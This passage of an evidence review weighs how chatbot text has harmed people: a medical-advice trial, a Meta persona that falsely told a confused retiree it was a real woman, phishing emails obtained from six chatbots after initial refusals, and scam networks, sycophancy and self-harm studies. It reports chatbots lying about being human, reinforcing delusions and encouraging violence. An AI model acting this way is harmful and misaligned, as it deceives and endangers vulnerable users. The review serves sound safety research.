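| Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
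| Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

The control group named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did. Its odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times theirs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.45 to 2.13. This implies that a little under half of the control group's answers named a relevant condition. The control group was also better at naming serious "red flag" conditions. None of the three chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right care. Only 43 per cent of all answers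 about care were right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

Bean and colleagues summarise this on their project page by saying that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. They did find this for naming conditions, but the summary overstates their result on choosing the level of care. That choice matters more to most patients, because someone who goes to hospital with the wrong idea of what they have still sees a doctor.

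The trial adds evidence relevant to the permissions argument that the cases and lawsuits can't, because participants were randomly assigned to use a chatbot or their usual sources. The difference in naming medical conditions is therefore very probably an effect of using a chatbot instead of those sources. The participants read different words and came away with different beliefs. Nobody was really ill, however, so the trial measured a hazard and doesn't show that anybody was hurt.

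### Where the right answer got lost

When the models were given the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one only about 69 per cent of the time, and the participants named one in about a third of their final answers. So roughly half of the participants who had been told of a relevant condition must have left it out.

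The drop in the first stage came largely from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

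In one example, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models also made mistakes that had little to do with symptoms users left out. In one conversation, a model gave someone in Britain part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

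At the second stage, people chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than if they had picked at random. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0 per cent were relevant. The participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were relevant.

This trial weakens the defence that a person always has to act on the text before it can cause injury. The participants were adults who had time to think and weren't frightened or in pain, yet they barely improved on the chatbot's answers. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some did better, though evidently too few to rely on. In one conversation about kidney pain, the participant noticed that Llama 3 had misunderstood and steered it to the right answer.

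Rob Eleveld, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, told SFGATE that there is "zero chance" of general-purpose models ever being safe for health questions, because they learned from everything on the internet. The trial suggests that he is wrong about the cause, at least for common conditions, because the models usually had the knowledge but it did not reach the people who needed it.

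### Why neither permissions nor model tests find the problem

A permission check on the three models would have found only that Command R+ searched the open internet before it answered. The other two relied on what they had learned in training. People who used Command R+ did about as well as the others at choosing the level of care, and if anything slightly worse at naming conditions. Removing web search would not have made the participants describe their symptoms more fully or choose better among the suggestions.

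Testing the model by itself is better than checking only its permissions, because it examines what the model writes, but the results can still mislead. A company that ran the ten scenarios through Llama 3 would have seen it name a relevant condition 99 per cent of the time, and might reasonably have thought the model was ready for patients.

Medical exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions. The models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60 per cent. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions for a condition, but fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

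The researchers also tried a cheaper substitute for human participants. They told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than the real people. Their results were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. The two sets of results were only weakly related for the level of care and showed no relationship for naming conditions. Presumably a language model playing a patient describes symptoms in terms that another language model handles well. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with human users before any product of this kind reaches the public, and these results suggest that simulated patients can't replace that testing.

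The trial has limits. Participants earned £2.25 each and were imagining an illness. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better, or worse if they panicked. The scenarios covered common conditions and included no questions about recreational drugs. The researchers added the tests of the models alone after registering their plan, but choosing a favourable comparison is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

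### Newer models

The most obvious objection to applying the trial's results today is that all three models are old. OpenAI's own figures show that models have improved. SFGATE reports that on the company's test of health conversations, the version Nelson used scored 32 per cent on "realistic" conversations and 0 per cent on "hard" ones. The test grades replies on several criteria, so a score of 32 per cent doesn't mean that two in three replies were dangerous. By August 2025 a newer model scored somewhat under 70 per cent on the realistic conversations. Some of this large gain may well reach patients, but the test doesn't measure what people do after reading the replies.

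Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. Given a full scenario, a perfect model would have named conditions only about five percentage points more often than these three did, so more medical knowledge can't close most of the gap. Knowledge could help more with choosing the level of care, where the models alone were wrong in over 40 per cent of cases. A model that asked about missing symptoms, and then gave one clear recommendation instead of two or three possibilities, might help a great deal with both tasks. Measuring that would take a new trial with people, because exam scores can't show it.

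The question is practical because OpenAI now has ChatGPT Health. Nelson's parents want it paused, and their lawyers at Tech Justice Law say it should stay paused until rigorous scientific testing and independent oversight have shown it to be safe. How to regulate such products as medical software is a separate matter.

### The comparison with search engines

Defenders of chatbots can fairly reply that people already get bad medical advice from search engines. The man who gave up chloride had been reading about salt before he asked ChatGPT, and he might have found the same fact about bromide on a chemistry page. A chatbot can also help a person who can't get a doctor's appointment. Sam Altman has spoken on television about users who typed in their symptoms, learned which test to ask their doctor for and were cured. Some of those stories are surely true, but he is less likely to hear from people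 whom a chatbot misled.

The control group in the Oxford trial supports part of this reply. People using their usual sources chose the wrong level of care in more than half of their answers, so the ordinary alternative is poor, and chatbot users did neither clearly better nor clearly worse. But the control group was better than the chatbot users at naming conditions. The trial also makes ordinary searching look somewhat better than it would in the many countries without an equivalent of the NHS website, which British participants could use. AI summaries were still rare in search results at the time of the trial, whereas someone who searches for a symptom today may read a language model's answer without having chosen to.

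People may also trust chatbots and search engines differently. After the trial, those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done no better than that group. Nelson had used ChatGPT like a search engine since high school. According to the complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), he told his mother that it had access to everything on the internet and so it "had to be right". A page of search results at least shows readers that sources disagree, and it doesn't praise their instincts.

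Even where the reply is right, it doesn't help the homework company, because it is about the quality of the advice and not about permissions. The comparison also has to be with what the particular user would otherwise have read. Someone in Britain with a rash or a headache would probably have read the NHS website, but a student who wants to mix drugs might have read an anonymous forum. The trial didn't test whether ChatGPT is better or worse than such a forum.

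## Deception and fraud: a false persona at Meta and phishing messages written on request

A chatbot can deceive its own user, or it can write messages that its user sends to deceive someone else. Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef from New Jersey, died in March 2025 after a Meta chatbot told him that it was a real woman and invited him to visit. The deception led to an accident, but it was not fraud, because nobody was trying to take his money. That year, scammers also used ChatGPT to write messages meant to get money from strangers, who usually saw only the messages.

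### "Big sis Billie"

Wongbandue was 76 and had suffered a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife, Linda, had booked him a dementia screening. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, is based on interviews with the family and a transcript of the chats. The whole transcript is about a thousand words long, so selective quotation is less of a concern than in the lawsuits, though no court has tested the account.

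Meta had created the persona "Big sis Billie" and offered it through Facebook Messenger, which Wongbandue also used to talk to friends in Thailand. His first message was the letter T, apparently a typing mistake. The replies soon became flirtatious. At first he called the chatbot his sister, told it that he'd had a stroke and was confused, and suggested meeting before going any further. It proposed visiting him that weekend, and he offered to go to it instead. He asked repeatedly whether it was real. "I'm REAL", it answered, and when he asked where it lived, it gave him an address in New York and a door code.

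On 25 March he packed a bag. His wife suspected that someone was luring him to the city to rob him. She and their daughter tried to talk him out of going, and she hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He set off for the train at 8.45 p.m., fell near a car park about two miles away and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

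The transcript leaves little doubt that he was on his way to the station that evening because of the chatbot. It didn't make him fall, though, and a confused man might have gone out in the dark on another night for another reason. His daughter Julie thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real, which is plausible given how often he asked whether it was. Nothing in Horwitz's account suggests that the chatbot could do anything except send messages in the chat.

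Wongbandue had time to think before acting on the chatbot's replies, which is a safeguard the homework company could also cite. He used that time to ask the right question, but he asked the chatbot. The chat opened with a notice that the messages were generated by AI, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the persona's name, next to the blue tick Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. New York now requires chatbots to disclose what they are at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. The opening notice is close to what Wongbandue already had, so it probably wouldn't have saved him, but a truthful answer to his question might have.

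### Meta's content rules

Meta's own rules didn't forbid the false answer. Horwitz obtained *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what to accept when they built and trained the company's chatbots. It didn't restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people or from proposing to meet them. It also allowed false information, because no policy required information to be accurate. It listed as acceptable a reply that presented healing crystals as the typical treatment for advanced colon cancer.

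The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which reproduces the reporters' prize-winning articles, adds that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The rules set some limits, such as barring definitive medical, legal or financial advice, and said that their examples weren't necessarily ideal replies. But they also permitted romantic conversations with children.

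Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages about children, which a spokesman, Andy Stone, called erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. As of August 2025, Meta had not changed the rules that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults. It declined to comment on Wongbandue's death or to explain why its chatbots could claim to be real people. Four months after he died, a Reuters reporter found Big sis Billie still proposing dates, including one at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

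Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's wish to keep people using its chatbots. Two of them said Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. So Meta had a commercial reason to allow flirtation, but that is very different from planning to rob the user.

Like OpenAI's instructions on suicide, these rules put in writing what the company would tolerate. A reviewer could have found the hazard, a chatbot that tells a confused person it is human and invites him somewhere, by reading them, without seeing any conversations. A list of the chatbot's permissions alone wouldn't have revealed it. Meta's Rule of Two wouldn't have helped either, because it doesn't cover what a chatbot claims to be.

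### Nine emails and 108 volunteers

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get money or sensitive information from people. Reuters (2025) tested whether six chatbots (ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) would write phishing emails aimed at older people. Most refused requests that made the purpose plain, but the reporters eventually obtained deceptive emails from all six.

The reporters joined Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, to test whether such emails work. They recruited 108 volunteers through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. The volunteers agreed to take part in a behavioural study about emails. From dozens of emails written by five of the chatbots, the reporters picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. They left out Gemini because there were few volunteers. *Can AI Models be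 Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that each person received one to three emails. Each email contained a unique link, and anyone who clicked it saw a page explaining the study.

Twelve of the 108 volunteers, or about 11 per cent, clicked a link. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 18 per cent. Heiding and Lermen describe the twelve as "compromised", which is a strong word for this. Nobody lost money or gave away bank details, so the study measured clicks, which are only a step towards a loss.

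Neither account describes a comparison group that received emails written by people, so the result shows that emails from chatbots can deceive some older readers, but not whether they do so better or worse than a human scammer's. Reuters mentions that 5.8 per cent of test emails succeeded when clients of Proofpoint, a security company, sent them to their own employees. That is a share of emails, so it isn't directly comparable with the 11 per cent, which is a share of people. The volunteers clicked on 12 of the 268 emails they received, or about 4.5 per cent. Even comparing this with the 5.8 per cent is loose, because the readers and the emails were different.

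The study's click rate could be too high or too low. Choosing the most persuasive emails probably raised it, as Reuters acknowledges, although a criminal would choose in the same way. The volunteers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were in a study about emails. The results also can't be used to rank the chatbots. Emails from Meta AI drew eight of the twelve clicks and those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none, but each chatbot contributed different emails, so their subjects could easily explain the difference.

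### Chatbots in real scam operations

The companies' own reports show that criminals do use chatbots, but give less information about how much the criminals gain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described accounts linked to Cambodia that translated and generated comments for romance-baiting. In this scam, someone poses as a friend or partner for weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Anthropic's August 2025 misuse report included a case study of a romance scam bot powered by AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams and fraud among seven areas in which the company disrupted misuse between December 2025 and August 2026.

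OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They used ChatGPT mostly for translation, messages to targets and social media posts. Some scammers pasted in a target's messages and asked for a reply in the voice of an invented investment expert. OpenAI concluded that the scammers were using AI to run existing schemes faster and on a larger scale, not to invent new ones.

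A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reported a similar pattern. OpenAI had banned a Cambodian network that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets and some victims lost thousands of dollars. These figures are only rough indications, because OpenAI couldn't verify the losses and sees only what scammers type into its products.

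Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 scam-centre insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal groups had forced to work as scammers in Southeast Asian compounds. In the 34 interviews that covered AI, from late 2024 onwards, every insider reported using ChatGPT in daily operations. The researchers found these people through charities and survivor networks, so the sample may not represent every compound. But three former forced labourers gave Reuters the same account, and one called ChatGPT the scammers' most-used AI tool.

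### Model and human operators compared

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment with a human comparison, which the phishing test lacked. They told volunteers they were studying how people form relationships online, and asked each to text two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One partner was a member of university staff, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that made it text like a person. Both followed a plan drawn from scammers' playbooks, though the conversations were platonic. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was a machine.

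Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner more overall than the human partner (p = 0.007, meaning a difference this large would be rare if the partners were equally trusted). The differences were largest in emotional trust and felt connection. The AI also scored higher on how reliable the partner seemed and on trust in online communication, but those differences could more easily be chance. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46 per cent of volunteers and the human partner 18 per cent.

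The second result is more striking but less certain. In a group of 22, those percentages mean that about ten people obeyed the AI and four obeyed the human. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but every volunteer received both requests, so its significance depends on how many people obeyed both. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, a standard exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If only three did, the p-value is about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, under different pretexts, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app.

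The human partners weren't scammers either. They had six hours of training and took part as part of their normal duties, while a real operator may have months of practice and face violence for missing a quota. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers might do better. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The fairest reading is that an AI agent could hold a stranger's trust for a week at least as well as a briefly trained amateur.

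Several volunteers briefly suspected the AI partner. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, accepted his denial and was sorry afterwards to learn that her new friend didn't exist. In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues told three companies' models to keep up a human persona and then asked them whether they were AIs, much the same question Wongbandue had asked Big sis Billie. Each model got five versions of the question, 20 times per version, and none ever admitted to being an AI.

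### The fraudster's own tools

A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write text already has the means to send it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one operation, which the company named "Date Bait", in enough detail to show who supplied what. The scammers, based in Cambodia, ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men and demanded increasingly large payments.

| Stage | What OpenAI's models supplied | What the scammers supplied |
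|---|---|---|
| Attracting targets | Advertising copy and a logo | Paid social media ads aimed at men interested in luxury |
| Building trust | A flirtatious receptionist's replies, and translation | Telegram accounts, fake dating sites and human operators |
| Taking money | Messages that pressed for payment | Bank transfers and digital wallets |

Removing the model's tools would change little in the middle column and nothing in the right-hand column. In Meta's Email-Bot example, the attacker needed the assistant's access because the private messages were in someone else's inbox. A fraudster has his own accounts, and the money he wants is with his targets, so he needs only text from the model, which a text-only chatbot supplies.

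The same is true when scammers automate the conversation. Part of Date Bait ran through OpenAI's API, which lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive text back. The scammers' software passed the model's replies to the targets. Even if OpenAI had given the model no tools, the scammers would still have had an automated receptionist. Much like Gressel's volunteers, the targets were talking to a chatbot without having chosen to, so this operation combined both kinds of deception.

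The middle column has one exception. Some networks used OpenAI's products to make pictures, including forged passports and a lawyer's fake membership card, as well as text. Image generation counts as a tool under a strict definition, and switching it off would have prevented those forgeries. This slightly supports the limited claim, though the scammers could have used another image program and would still have had the messages.

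Requiring human approval, as in OWASP's example of a user who must press "send", also fails here, because the user wants the victim to believe the email and will press the button. The victim might object, but she doesn't know that a chatbot wrote it.

The provider can still refuse to write the message, or filter it, but the words may look innocent. Appeals for a real charity and an invented one can be identical, and as Heiding and Lermen point out, content alone can't reveal the sender's intention. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, which stopped before anyone asked for money. None of the filters correctly identified any of them, because the scammer mostly seems kind up to that point. One of the same filters caught nearly 98 per cent of a separate set of tax scams, which are full of threats.

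Banning accounts is more useful, because investigators can look at a pattern instead of a single message. OpenAI found the network it banned in 2026 after a tip from WhatsApp. But scammers often try to start again after a ban, so the provider has to keep looking.

Restrictions on access can work well against fraud if they apply to the fraudster's tools instead of the model's. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked on one of the study's emails. He had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. Taiwan took several measures against scam ads, including making social media companies verify their advertisers. Its digital ministry told Reuters that the rate of investment scam ads fell by 96 per cent. In Meta's internal tests, verification alone reduced scam ads by up to 29 per cent, but Meta's systems showed many of the blocked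 ads to people in other countries.

### How much the chatbot adds

In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, about 87 per cent of the workforce handled the stages of a scam before senior staff take over to extract the money. Replacing even part of that work with chatbots would save the criminals a great deal if models became cheap enough. For now, chatbots may add very little to what con artists could already do with persuasive letters. The insiders interviewed said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through an API, and none of them reported a scam that ran from start to finish without people.

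The objection is weaker when applied to scale. Insiders described using ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Machine translation already existed, and some workers pasted its output into ChatGPT to make it sound natural, so ChatGPT may have improved fluency more than access. A few compounds had begun testing a system in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. The size of these gains is unknown. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, but that figure doesn't separate scams that used AI from scams that didn't.

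The evidence on success is mixed. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) studied emails that a model created from a few facts about the recipient. Reuters reports that an earlier study led by Heiding, with university students, found that ChatGPT's phishing emails could be just as effective as ones written by people. Emails of that quality would be a large improvement for a criminal who writes badly in the victim's language, though not for one who already employs a good writer. OpenAI thinks other factors mattered more in the operations it described in February 2026, and that well-targeted ads were a key reason Date Bait attracted targets. The company has an interest in playing down its product's part, but the claim is believable because even a perfect message works only if someone reads it.

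OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. A ban on discussing scams would eliminate this benefit. But the ratio doesn't measure losses, and a person who checks a suspicious message protects mainly herself, while a scammer can send one well-translated script to hundreds of people.

The chatbot, then, probably helps modestly with each scam and more with increasing the number of people a single scammer can reach. This should not reassure the homework company much. If its assistant would add little to a fraud, the reason is that fraudsters can already write or can use another model, not that the assistant has no email account.

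## How far the evidence shows that chatbots caused harm

People who ask whether a chatbot caused a death may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether its words contributed, meaning that they played a real part in the events that led to the death. The second is whether the words were necessary, meaning that the person would have lived without them. The third is whether, across a whole population, more people die each year because chatbots exist.

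These questions can have different answers. Suppose that in one year chatbots cause 50 suicides and prevent 80. The total falls by 30, but the 50 people who died would have lived without the chatbots. A chatbot can also contribute to harm that could have happened without it. If ChatGPT writes the message a scammer uses to deceive someone, it contributes to the harm even if the scammer could have written a message himself.

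In the clinical case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors describe the chatbot as one of several interacting factors that affected their patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and mental state. They didn't consider it the primary cause of the patient's psychosis.

### What each case supports

| Case | Best evidence | Did the words contribute? | Were they necessary? |
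|---|---|---|---|
| Jaswant Singh Chail | Court findings | Probably to his resolve, and to his surrender | Probably not, since he already had the plan and the crossbow |
| Bromide poisoning | Peer-reviewed case report, without the chat log | Probably, on the patient's account | Unknown |
| Thongbue Wongbandue | Full transcript seen by a journalist | Yes, to the journey on which he fell | Probably, for a journey that evening |
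| Sam Nelson | Chat logs seen by a journalist | Plausibly | Unknown, since he already used the drugs |
| Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine | Messages quoted in untested complaints | Plausibly | Unknown |
| Suzanne Adams | Her killer's own videos, and untested complaints | Probably, by reinforcing his delusions about her | Unknown |
| Tumbler Ridge | Company statements | Little public evidence | Unknown |
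| Scam networks | Company reports and interviews with insiders | Yes, to the messages | Often not |

The more reliable sources don't always support a strong claim that a chatbot caused harm. The court findings about Chail are the most carefully tested evidence in the table, but he hurt nobody, and the clearest effect the judge accepted was that a chatbot's reply helped to stop him. The doctors who treated the man with bromism measured the bromide precisely but never saw the chatbot answer he had read. The complaints about Setzer and Raine are weaker sources, but they quote the messages.

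Company statements need the most care, because the company is usually being sued or later will be. They are more credible when they go against the company's interest. For example, on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

The broad claim allows no exceptions, so one well-established contribution to a serious harm is enough to disprove it. The best example is the death of Wongbandue, who was confused when a chatbot told him that it was real and gave him an address. He died after a fall on his way there. Fraud is a second example, and it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Scammers have used ChatGPT's messages on real targets, though OpenAI couldn't verify what the targets lost. Neither example comes from a lawsuit, so the broad claim would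 still be false if OpenAI and Character Technologies won every case against them.

A safety case would be of little use if it counted a chatbot as a cause of harm only when the harm could not have happened without it. A defender might argue for that definition and reply that nobody has proved the chatbot was necessary. But a school wouldn't accept a faulty gas heater because the pupils it made ill might have caught something else.

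### Why more cases don't give a rate

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how much harm chatbots caused, because it mostly reflects how many people found a lawyer. Lawyers and reporters prefer cases with a sympathetic victim and a shocking chat log. A family that finds nothing alarming on a dead child's laptop has no reason to contact either. Publicity also brings more cases forward, so the burst of complaints against OpenAI in October 2026 doesn't mean that ChatGPT had become more dangerous that month.

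Some overlap between chatbot use and suicide would happen by chance. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's population. If they were as likely to die by suicide as everyone else, about one in ten people who died by suicide in a given week would have used ChatGPT that week, even if it had no effect on them. Chatbot use before a death is therefore almost no evidence that the chatbot contributed to it, but the content of the messages in the Setzer and Raine cases is evidence of more than coincidence.

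Prior illness makes even detailed cases hard to interpret. Heavy use may have been a symptom of Setzer's and Raine's distress as well as a cause, and the same may be true of patients who become psychotic while using a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the reports of psychosis so far can suggest mechanisms, such as sycophantic replies reinforcing delusions, but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

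The evidence that might distinguish between these explanations is often missing. Patients may tell a doctor that they use a chatbot without saying what they typed. Companies hold the full logs, and families usually have only part of them. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that would compare patients' logs with their history and treatment records. The comparison could show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

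The people whom chatbots helped hardly appear in this record, because people don't sue over conversations that went well. There could be many of them. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that between 25 and 50 per cent of the people sampled use chatbots for mental health. The estimates come from surveys in Germany and the UK and from samples of American chatbot users. In a randomised trial, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. This is good evidence that text can help, but a chatbot designed for therapy may behave very differently from a general-purpose one such as GPT-4o.

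### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives the best-known figures on scale. It estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder applied these shares to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The groups overlap, so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

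These figures measure distress among ChatGPT's users, not how much harm ChatGPT caused. A suicide hotline would report a far higher share of suicidal callers, because people call it when they are already suicidal.

The figures are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose only 0.05 per cent of users were at risk, and the detector caught them all but also wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the others. It would flag about 0.15 per cent of users, two thirds of whom would not be at risk.

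How ChatGPT answers these users matters more for a safety case. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated tests scored the updated GPT-5 as following the company's guidelines 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the August version. Multiplying the remaining 9 per cent by 1.2 million users would not give the number of dangerous conversations a week, because OpenAI chose test conversations that models tend to fail, and a reply can miss the guidelines without being dangerous. The clinicians who graded replies for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the standard is somewhat unclear.

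OpenAI's estimates do establish that the company could foresee harm. Since October 2025 at the latest, it has known that very large numbers of suicidal people probably use its product every week.

### What the chat logs contain

Two studies from 2026 examined real conversations on a large scale. One sampled ordinary use and the other looked only at people who had come to harm, so they have nearly opposite strengths.

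*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. When the paper came out, two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, which happens when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Claude models classified the conversations so that no researcher had to read private chats.

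About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example through a reply that confirmed a delusion. The most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement, and outright invention was rare. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis. This figure is more recent than OpenAI's estimate of suicidal users, but it counts conversations instead of people and covers many kinds of trouble, so comparing the two can't show whether distress is rising.

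"Potential" means only that a conversation could have misled someone, so the researchers also looked for signs that it had. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or roughly 720 in the sample, users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted in ways that seemed to go against their own values, and many regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since most people who regret taking advice don't go back and tell the chatbot.

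This is the closest thing available to a rate, but it covers only apparent effects in one company's product. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of these users would have reached the same beliefs with a search engine or a credulous friend. It also doesn't measure fraud, because the researchers filtered out users with malicious intentions.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This matters for companies that train on user approval, because if users like replies that mislead them, their ratings aren't evidence that the replies are safe.

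In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), a Stanford-led team, collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. Many of the users came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. A language model labelled the messages, and two researchers checked every message it had marked as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts.

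The researchers confirmed that users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent, or about seven cases. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbots encouraged these thoughts, 33.3 per cent and 17 per cent. Even the lower figure amounts to about 14 replies. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, "do it with her beside you".

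Moore and colleagues report that one of the 19 users died by suicide. The researchers were looking for people who had come to harm, so this isn't the death rate among chatbot users in general. Nor can the study show what caused the delusions. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, for example, but a user who is falling in love with a chatbot would keep talking anyway. The logs do show that models in real use sometimes encouraged people who had just said they wanted to hurt themselves or others. That is a hazard the company has to address in its safety case, whether or not anyone can trace a particular death to it.

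### What doctors have recorded

Clinical records cover patients who haven't sued anyone or contacted a journalist. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Danish psychiatrists searched the records of patients in one region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose illness chatbot use seemed to have made worse, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Futurism reports that the search covered about 54,000 patients and found 181 mentions of chatbots.

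Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07 per cent, but this isn't a rate of harm. Doctors there don't routinely ask patients about chatbots, as PsyPost points out, so the search found only patients who happened to mention them. Those patients might also have got worse without using chatbots. The number of such notes rose over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, said that part of the rise probably reflects greater awareness among staff (NR Times, *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*). He still thinks that the study missed most cases, and he may well be right, but notes like these can't show how many it missed.

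Doctors can occasionally examine the chat log as well as the patient. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis, who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. The log showed the chatbot encouraging the belief and telling her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping badly. The case supports the claim that the chatbot contributed to her delusion about as well as a single case can, but it doesn't show whether she would have developed it without the chatbot.

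Research on clinical records is still at an early stage. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a review of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) note that earlier evidence consists mainly of case reports, viewpoints and simulations, apart from one Danish analysis.

### Experiments with text alone

Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers decide at random who reads what. The Oxford trial of medical advice used this method to study how well people named illnesses, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used it to study persuasion. In the four persuasion experiments, 6,923 people held typed conversations with either an AI or a human and were not told which.

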